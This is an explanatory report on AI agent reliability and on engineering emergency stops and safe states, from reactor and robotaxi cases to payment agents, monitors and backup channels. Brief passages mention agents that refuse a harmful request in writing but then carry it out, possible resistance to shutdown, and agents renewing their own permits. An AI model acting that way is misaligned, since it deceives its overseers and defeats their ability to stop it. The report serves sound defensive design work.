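In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. They divided each model's error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

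Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. However, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of the models. Length itself is therefore probably not the cause, but an unusually long run may be a sign that the agent is in difficulty.

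Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has a score of 20, with 12 from bias and 8 from variance. Incoherence rises from 25 to 40 per cent even though both kinds of error have fallen.

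Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tests offer only limited support for this conclusion, because nearly all had clear right answers. They also expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards a badly chosen objective. Consistent resistance to shutdown would be a bias of this kind, and the tests were not designed to find it.

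Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data. The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over that period, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which barely changed on the general tasks. Most models handled failed tools well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

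Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The scoring formula helps explain this result. The score for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the proportion of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds every time, while an agent that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. A larger model that begins to solve a task some of the time therefore becomes more useful but scores lower for consistency. It is still harder for an operator to plan for than an agent that always fails the task, because its failures are unpredictable.

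The newest models also broke fewer of the customer-service rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. Another AI model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

### More tools and more agents

An agent with more tools has more ways to go wrong, but it doesn't necessarily fail more often. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six sets of tasks that offered between 2 and 16 tools. Success rates were higher where there were more tools, but each set of tasks had a fixed number of tools, so the tasks themselves may explain this. The number of tools is probably a better guide to how much damage an agent could do than to how often it fails. For example, an agent without any means of sending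 email can't leak a file that way, even if it makes many errors.

The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent with the same computing budget. In a Minecraft planning task where each step depended on the one before, agents working separately succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a single agent.

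Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused, not of the increase in failed tasks. Across all the tasks, teams of separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent). The amplification figures did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

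Whether an error spreads depends on what the next agent does with it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures this with a factor that is above 1 if a chain of agents adds to the factual errors and below 1 if it removes them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single small error in systems built with six common frameworks and found that it could cause widespread failure. Adding a layer that traced and checked the messages between agents kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs, which is a large improvement, although up to 11 per cent could still end in failure.

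A designer may be able to find the weak points before connecting the agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to flawed input, then used those measurements to predict how badly errors would affect the whole system. Across six arrangements of agents, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A perfect ranking would score 1. All their agents used Qwen models, so the method may work less well for systems that mix models from different makers.

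### Safe steps that add up to a violation

The compounding formula treats each step as either right or wrong, but a sequence of acceptable steps can also cause harm. An agent might read customer records, write a summary and email it to a colleague. Each action is reasonable, but if the email includes the raw records, the agent has leaked private data.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied 357 runs of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, mostly using Claude Sonnet. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They counted a violation when an agent had both accessed sensitive data and used the network in a way it could not undo.

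| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Debugging code | 67 | 3% |

The differences are striking, but the highest figures are probably too high. The labels depended on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent, so an agent that removed every private detail before emailing a summary could still be counted as a violator. The paper's claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation also follows largely from its model, in which exposure to data can only increase and the agent never finishes its task, whereas the real runs averaged about eight steps.

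Dhodapkar and Pishori used the records to build a monitor that estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In a test on 72 runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised 4 false alarms among the 34 safe runs. Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97 per cent of the violating runs and falsely flagged 12 per cent of the safe ones. Designers can use this rule to identify, before an agent starts, which tasks need the closest supervision.

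*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem. In its tests, several models refused a harmful request in writing but later began to carry it out, because the surrounding software did not treat the refusal as final. An operator should therefore judge what an agent is doing by its actions, not its statements.

### Code that AI tools write

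AI coding tools could also affect the complexity of ordinary software, including the harnesses that run agents. METR notes that many agents write code much faster than human engineers. If a team uses that speed to write more code and update it more often, and fault density stays the same, its software will contain more faults and each fault will have had less running time in which to appear. Both changes raise Bishop and Bloomfield's limit.

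This would happen even if the tools wrote code that was no more tangled than a person's. A team can check whether their code is more tangled by comparing the branching and coupling of modules of similar length from before and after it adopted the tools. Passing tests are not enough to answer that question. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when assessors judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

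### Errors per task and errors in total

Larger and newer models generally make fewer errors on a fixed task. The Qwen3 results show this for size, and the customer-service tests show it for rule breaches. But how often an operator needs the stop depends on the total number of serious failures, which is the rate of serious failures per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose a company's agent fails seriously on 2 per cent of 1,000 tasks a day. If a better model fails seriously on 0.5 per cent, and the company gives it 20,000 tasks a day, serious failures rise from 20 a day to 100.

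People may also give a better agent longer tasks. If they always choose tasks at its 80% horizon, a fifth will fail however capable the agent becomes.

Most of these failures will not need an emergency stop. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern in which most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to serious failures. Designers need to count serious failures separately, and a short trial may not include any.

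If 1 per cent of tasks led to a serious failure, the chance of completing 300 tasks without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the tasks are independent and typical of later use, a trial of 300 tasks without a serious failure is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. At 100,000 tasks a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 1,000 serious failures, and a shutdown mechanism that fails 2 per cent of the times it is used would fail to stop about 20 of them.

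## Choosing the state to stop in

A stop that works every time can still do harm if it leaves the system in a dangerous state. A designer therefore has to choose the state the system should stop in before deciding how to build the stop. For many machines the choice is easy, because they cannot crush anyone once they stop moving.

### How machines stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. JVL, a motor manufacturer, reproduces the definitions in one of its manuals:

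- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

Some machines stop faster if their motors brake them before the power is cut. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute after its motor loses power, whereas the motor could brake it in a few seconds. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. ABB's robot manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm and the controller cuts their power after about one second. The drawback is that the motors stay powered for that extra second even if the controller is faulty.

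A category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies because the machine still has power, so a fault or a stray command could set it moving again. *Stop Category*, by wenglor, restricts it to changes of operating mode and rules it out where there is danger.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. According to the overview of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a single human action must trigger the stop, which must always be available and override the machine's other functions. The ISO (1996) edition also required that the override not impair any means of releasing trapped people. If a press has closed on someone's hand, for example, rescuers may need power to open it.

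The standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Designers of such machines need to find another safe state.

### When standing still is not safe

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, although a sudden halt can injure riders. Stopping a plant all at once could destroy it.

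Imagine a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. Pumps feed in the chemicals, a stirrer mixes them and cold water carries the heat away. If an operator cuts the power to everything, the feed stops, but so do the stirring and the cooling. The chemicals already in the vessel go on reacting, and the vessel may overheat and burst. A safer shutdown has an order:

1. Close the feed valves.
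2. Keep stirring and cooling until the remaining chemicals have reacted.
3. Release the pressure.
4. Stop the stirrer and the cooling pump.

The emergency button should start this sequence. The designer also has to plan for a power cut before anyone presses the button, and the right response differs from part to part. When the power fails, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the cooling-water valve. The cooling also needs its own source of power or a tank high enough to supply water by gravity.

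An aircraft cannot safely stop until it lands, so in flight only individual functions can be stopped. For example, a pilot who distrusts the autopilot disconnects it and flies by hand. This is safe only if the pilot is ready to take over, so the pilot's readiness is part of the safe state.

A driverless car is a harder case than either. It can stop within seconds, but whether and where it should stop depends on its surroundings.

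### The robotaxi that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath, then began to pull over.

Cruise (2024) filed an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent with California's utilities regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its timings with those in an accompanying law firm's report:

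| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is still moving |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The taxi reached 7.7 miles per hour while dragging her. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not held back a wheel.

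Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to either pull the taxi out of traffic or keep it still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, which called for a pullover. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover would have ended, but its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly. Exponent found that both errors contributed to the taxi's movement after the collision.

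Cruise also had a plan that ranked faults in the car itself in five levels, by how much driving ability remained. A car at level 1 kept operating, one at level 3 pulled over to the side of the road, and one at level 5 stopped in its lane. The plan is sensible, but it covers only the car's condition, not how well the software has interpreted the surroundings. Just before the crash, the taxi had no fault that reduced its ability to drive, so by this measure it was fully fit to drive. Even a car with no faults has good reason to stay where it is after hitting something it cannot identify.

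The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision, even if it blocks the road. He also suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designers to prefer pulling over.

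Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the corrected version, the taxi would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so road testing alone was unlikely to reveal that the chosen state was wrong.

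### The robotaxis that waited in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The staff advise the car but do not drive it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

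According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and a backlog built up while cars waited in the road. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data Waymo submitted to the state regulator. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The number of cars that stalled was probably lower than the 1,500 or more given in some accounts, because one car could stop several times.

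SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

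Koopman wanted the Cruise taxi to stop and wait for help. When one car does this at one junction, it is usually a nuisance at worst. It becomes dangerous when a single cause makes many cars stop, because together they block the roads and have to wait for the same staff.

Suppose that the staff can answer 25 requests a minute and that cars normally send 10, so each car pauses for only seconds. If a power cut raises this to 30 requests a minute, which is 20 per cent more than the staff can handle, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting. A new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front, and the stopped car blocks the road in the meantime.

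Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but it does not settle what a car should do when nobody answers its request. During the outage, Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, an ordered process similar to shutting down an industrial plant.

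A rule that bases the safe state on why the car stopped could cover both the Cruise taxi, which should have stayed still, and the Waymo cars, which should have got out of the way. After a collision, a car should stay put until someone has checked around and under it. If it has hit nothing and is only unsure about a junction, it should wait for a limited time and then park off the traffic lane if its sensors show a clear path. Designers can set such rules in advance, but the rules have to specify the trigger, the time limit and what the car should do if the preferred state is unavailable. Designers also need to simulate the whole fleet entering that state at the same time.

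### A payment run that stops halfway

Actions started by office software can continue after the software stops. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, has been completed or can still be stopped.

Suppose that a company's agent has to pay 1,000 supplier invoices of £400 each. It starts at 10:00 and sends 20 payments a minute. At 10:30 an employee notices that it is using an out-of-date list of bank accounts, and stops it. The agent has sent 600 payments by then, and the run looks like this:

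| State of the payment | Number | Value | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued inside the company | 400 | £160,000 | Cancel it |
| Accepted by the bank but not settled | 148 | £59,200 | Ask the bank to cancel it, if there is still time |
| Settled, so the recipient has the money | 450 | £180,000 | Ask for the money back, or report the loss |
| Sent, with no reply from the bank | 2 | £800 | Find out what happened to it |

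The stop has certainly saved only the £160,000 in the queue, and even that depends on where the queue is. If the agent had uploaded all 1,000 payments to the bank in one file at 10:00, stopping it at 10:30 would have saved nothing. To make the stop useful, a designer should therefore hold payments inside the company for as long as possible and release them in small batches.

The 148 accepted payments are the most urgent, because each one may settle while the staff are still investigating. Some settled payments may be reversible, depending on the payment system and the law, but a reversal is often a new payment from the recipient, which needs their cooperation. If a recipient has spent the money and will not return it, the company may only be able to report the loss.

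The two payments without a reply are awkward because the agent sent them just before it stopped, and the company's records cannot show whether the bank received them. Sending them again may pay the suppliers twice, while marking them as paid may leave the suppliers with nothing. Programmers usually deal with this by giving every payment a unique reference and saving it before sending the instruction. The staff can then ask the bank about that reference. If the bank's system rejects repeated references, they can also resend the instruction without paying twice.

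A stop can also leave the company's own records inconsistent. To make one payment, the agent might reserve the money in the budget, send the instruction to the bank and then mark the invoice as paid. A stop between the last two steps leaves a paid invoice that looks unpaid. Within a single database, programmers prevent this by grouping the steps into a transaction, which either finishes completely or has no effect. They usually cannot include the bank in the company's transaction, so someone has to compare the company's records with the bank's before any restart.

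### Pausing, narrowing permissions and ending the program

At 10:30 the employee could pause the agent, take away some of its permissions or end its program altogether.

Pausing does the least damage. The agent takes no new steps but keeps its working memory and connections, so staff can examine what it was doing and resume the run if the alarm was false. Pausing resembles a category 2 stop and shares the weakness that someone can restart the agent by mistake. If the agent still holds the company's credentials (the passwords and keys to its accounts), it can then start making payments again, so a pause is more suitable when staff have doubts about the task than when they have doubts about the agent.

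Narrowing permissions stops the most harmful actions and lets other work continue. The employee might withdraw the agent's power to send payments but still let it read the bank's replies. The Gulf News article recommends dividing permissions this way from the start, since an agent that reviews invoices does not need the power to release money. However, narrowing permissions blocks only the harmful actions that someone has anticipated. An agent that cannot pay anyone might still be able to change a supplier's bank details, and the next payment run would then send the money to the wrong account.

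Ending the program prevents the widest range of further actions by that copy of the agent, so it is the best choice when nobody understands what the agent is doing. It also discards the agent's unsaved memory and may interrupt a payment partway through. Staff may hesitate to end the program if every false alarm means an afternoon of checking records.

A designer can combine these methods, as in a category 1 stop. The stop first withdraws permission to pay, then waits perhaps 60 seconds for the bank's last replies, and then ends the program whether or not they have arrived. In the example, this would probably have settled the status of the two unanswered payments. A separate, ordinary program should record the replies, because an agent that has used the wrong accounts may also keep the wrong records.

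Letting the agent finish its whole batch before stopping would be a poor substitute for a category 1 stop. Braking a saw blade reduces the danger throughout the delay, but each extra minute of this payment run sends another £8,000 to the wrong accounts.

### What EU law means by a safe state

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of such a system to enable the people overseeing it to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The wording implies that a system can stop in an unsafe state, but the Act does not define a safe one.

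Perez lists other questions the requirement leaves open, including who may stop the system and when, what should happen if it resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The gap extends beyond Europe. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements for a stop. None of them fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when the system may start again.

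Providers have more time to answer these questions because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts.

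A single legal definition of the safe state could hardly fit both a recruitment tool and a lift, so letting the provider choose it makes some sense. But the safe state depends on how each customer uses the system, which the provider may not know. The provider and the customer therefore need to agree on the safe state for each use and write it down in terms that someone can check.

An agent that pays suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk, but its owner would benefit from the same exercise. The safe state might be one in which no more payment instructions can leave the company, staff know the status of every payment already sent, and the queue stays locked until an employee approves the list of accounts.

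## Building a stop that does not depend on the software it stops

A designer who has chosen a safe state still needs a stop that can put the system in that state after the software has failed. The water tank's 30-minute limit cannot do this, because a crash of the control program disables it too. Gaps like this seem to be common. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop would have been possible, most of those involving agents or physical harm lacked the technical means to stop the system, and most of the others lacked anyone with the authority to do so.

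Two parts of a system can run on separate computers and still share a power supply, a clock, a sensor or a designer's mistaken assumption. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the designer has to ask what happens to the stop when each shared thing fails.

### Stops that act when a signal disappears

The simplest independent stop needs no software. In a typical emergency circuit, current flows through the stop button and any other safety switches to an electromagnet, which holds the motor's power contacts closed against a spring. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and the spring opens the contacts. A cut wire or a power failure also opens the contacts. A float switch just below the tank's rim, wired into this circuit, would stop the pump whatever the program was doing.

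Such circuits can still fail. A heavy current can weld the contacts together so that the spring can't separate them, so designers often put two sets of contacts in series and prevent a restart if either set has stayed closed. Two damaged wires can also touch and bypass the button. Every brief power cut stops the machine, and staff who tire of these false stops may bypass the circuit themselves.

A dead-man control lets a machine run only while a person keeps holding the control. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle, and letting go applies the brakes. But a driver who collapses may not let go. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal down. The train derailed at speed and seven people died. Many hand-held controls for industrial robots now stop the robot if the operator either releases the switch or squeezes it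 hard, since a frightened person may do either. A dead-man control suits a job where someone watches one machine continuously, but not a program that runs overnight.

A watchdog is a separate timer that acts when a program stops sending it regular pulses. The program controlling a tank's pump, for example, might have to send a pulse every second, and the timer would cut the pump's power after five seconds without one. If a small routine driven by the computer's clock sends the pulse, the pulses can continue after the task that controls the pump has stopped running. A better design sends the pulse only when every important task has reported finishing its latest cycle. Even then, a program that is correctly following a wrong requirement will keep sending pulses, so watchdogs catch frozen programs much better than bad decisions. The designer also has to check what happens after the watchdog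 acts, because if it restarts the program and the program begins by switching on the pump, the pump will have stopped for only seconds.

For software that acts through online accounts, the equivalent is a permit that expires unless a separate program renews it. The operator stops the agent by stopping the renewals, which works even if nobody can reach the agent. The drawback is that the agent can keep acting until its permit expires. The agent in the invoice example sent 20 payments a minute, each of £400. If the company's payment gateway accepts each permit for five minutes, up to 100 more payments, worth £40,000, can go out after the operator decides to stop the agent. A 30-second permit reduces that to ten payments, worth £4,000, but any outage of the renewal program longer than 30 seconds then halts all payments.

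The gateway has to check the permit at every payment, not only when the agent logs in, and the agent must not hold a credential that lets it renew its own permit. The gateway must also calculate the permit's age correctly past midnight. If it used the tank program's faulty subtraction, it would never reject a five-minute permit issued at 23:58, because the calculated age could never exceed one minute.

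### A simple controller in reserve

All these designs stop the service as well as the danger. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, is meant to keep the service running by switching control from a complex program to a simple, thoroughly checked one.

Suppose the tank's owner installs a program that learns when electricity is cheap and fills the tank at those times. A separate checker holds the only connection to the pump, and works as follows:

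1. The complex program sends a command for the pump.
2. The checker reads the water level and works out whether the simple controller could still prevent an overflow if it took over at the next check.
3. If it could, the checker passes the command on. If not, it disconnects the complex program and lets the simple controller run the pump.

A pump that fills the tank in 15 minutes raises the level by 6.7 percentage points a minute. If the checker reads the level every 30 seconds and the pump can take another 30 seconds to stop, the water can rise for a minute after the last satisfactory reading. To prevent an overflow, the checker must therefore take over by the time the tank is about 93 per cent full.

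Simplex suits software that changes often. The owner can update the complex program every week, and its new faults matter less because the checker and the simple controller stay the same and accumulate hours of use. But the margin depends on the pump. If the owner fits one that is twice as fast, the checker has to hand over control by 87 per cent, and a setting of 93 will be too late. A stuck level sensor would give the checker and both controllers a wrong reading, so the float switch is still worth having.

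The approach works only where a simple controller can keep the system safe. For a car on an empty road, that might mean braking in a straight line. No simple program can write good email replies, so the reserve controller for an email agent can do little more than hold all outgoing messages, though that may still be safe enough.

An alarm from an independent checker is also useless if another part of the system discards it. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in other tanks. Two computers shared the job of moving it, and the aircraft's logic gave control to whichever seemed healthier. The computer it selected could not send its commands to the pumps. A third device monitored the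 fuel levels independently, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the rule was meant to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. They recommend checking conditions that directly affect the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank, instead of whether each component meets its specification. In the A340, the mistake was in the specification.

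The international engineering body IEEE (2024) has published IEEE 7009, a standard for designing these mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A scale is more useful than a pass or fail result because a buyer could ask for a stronger mechanism where the possible harm is greater. The abstract of *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* lists inadequate models of the surroundings as a cause of failure, alongside environmental stress and worn components, so broken hardware is not the only reason the standard is needed.

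*IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7009) has an evidence base of 505 sources, only 70 of which are empirical studies. Wallace, who chairs the working group, warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. A designer can reasonably use IEEE 7009 to organise requirements, but would still need separate evidence of how often a particular stop fails.

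### What a second stop is worth

Suppose the tank has two stops, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each stop's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as a flooded cable duct. The chance of losing both has two parts:

- from shared causes: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- from separate causes that coincide: (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00009

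The total is 0.00059, or about 6 in 10,000. The pair is still about 17 times as reliable as one stop, but shared causes account for 85 per cent of the remaining risk. Adding a third stop of the same kind hardly helps, assuming that the shared cause disables all three:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per 10,000 demands, two stops | Joint failures per 10,000 demands, three stops |
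|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Reducing the shared causes of failure from 5 to 1 per cent helps far more than adding a third stop. This means giving each stop a different sensor, power supply and cable route, and preferably a different physical principle.

Two programs can also fail together without any shared part. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently, and explain that some demands are harder than others for any program. Suppose nine demands in ten are easy, and each program fails on 0.1 per cent of them. The rest are hard, and each program fails on 9.1 per cent of those. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of demands overall. Even if the programs fail independently on demands of each kind, both fail on about 0.1 × 0.091² of all demands, or 8 in 10,000. Multiplying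 their overall failure rates would give 1 in 10,000.

The general formula for the joint failure probability is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two overall failure probabilities, and each θ is a program's chance of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive when both programs tend to find the same demands hard. Assessors rarely have a good way to estimate it. Using two different programs can still be well worth doing. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus has flown such flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure where the designs were diverse. The difficulty is in claiming a specific figure in advance.

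### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by having assessors estimate the chance that the second channel is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. Channel A is complex and certain to fail sometimes. Channel B, which they call "possibly perfect", is so simple that it may contain no relevant fault, in which case it will never fail however often the operator uses it.

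If either channel can bring the system to its safe state, the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid here because B either has a fault or does not before any demand arrives, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Once A's failure probability is known, learning that B has a fault therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand.

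If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The claim that B is 99 per cent likely to be perfect is quite modest, yet if it holds, the system fails at most a hundredth as often as A alone.

The result holds only if the channels share almost no other mechanism, such as a program that chooses between them. "Perfect" also has to mean that B always does what safety requires, so a program that exactly follows a mistaken specification is not perfect. The calculation leaves out hardware breakdowns, which an assessor has to add separately.

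Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and their doubts may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the plant needs, assessors should also worry about B, whose developers may have misunderstood it in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability that something common to both channels defeats them:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

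They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the earlier figures, the bound becomes 2 in 100,000. If the designers improved both A and B until each probability was 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore more useful to re-examine what the channels share than to keep improving the channels themselves.

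Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed a related method that treats doubt differently, in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The 85 per cent is the assessor's confidence in that limit, not a failure rate, and the remaining 15 per cent of doubt means that the system could be much worse.

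A single fault in B would disprove the claim of perfection, so if the final testing or analysis revealed one, Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel rather than repair it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Hard-wired circuits are good candidates for B. The idea grew out of a British reactor that paired about 100,000 lines of protection software with a hard-wired circuit. A float switch and a spring could also serve as B. A second AI model that checks the first would not qualify, because nobody could plausibly claim that it will never fail. It might still catch many mistakes, but models with similar training may find the same cases hard, so their failure rates should not be multiplied to estimate how often both will fail.

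A second channel also adds false stops, since either channel can stop the system on its own. For example, if a plant needs its stop twice a year, would lose £10 million each time the stop failed, and has a stop that fails on 2 in 100,000 demands, the expected loss is £400 a year. If the complex channel also stops the plant needlessly once every two years, at £50,000 a time, those false stops cost £25,000 a year. A backup with a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would cause ten false stops a year adds another £5,000 to the expected annual cost. Most of the expected cost therefore comes from unnecessary stops. This makes it tempting to loosen or bypass the stop, and designers should count that temptation among the risks.

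### The Toyota dispute

From the early 2000s, drivers of Toyota and Lexus cars complained of sudden acceleration. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a borrowed Lexus after an unsuitable floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and sticking pedals, but critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which software reads the pedal and opens the throttle.

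The US government asked NASA to investigate. Lexus Enthusiast (2011) reproduces the official announcement that NASA's engineers had examined more than 280,000 lines of code and, with the road-safety regulator NHTSA, had exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. According to the National Academies, NHTSA also reviewed consumer complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. The US Department of Transportation quoted NASA's lead engineer as finding no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The transportation secretary went further, declaring that there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

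NASA cautioned in its report that failing to find proof did not show that the electronics could not be responsible. The Legal Examiner, a law blog, lists faults that the investigators did find. One, combined with certain driver actions, could make the throttle jump by 15 degrees, possibly without recording an error code. Others opened it by less than 5 degrees, enough to raise the idling speed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the findings, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

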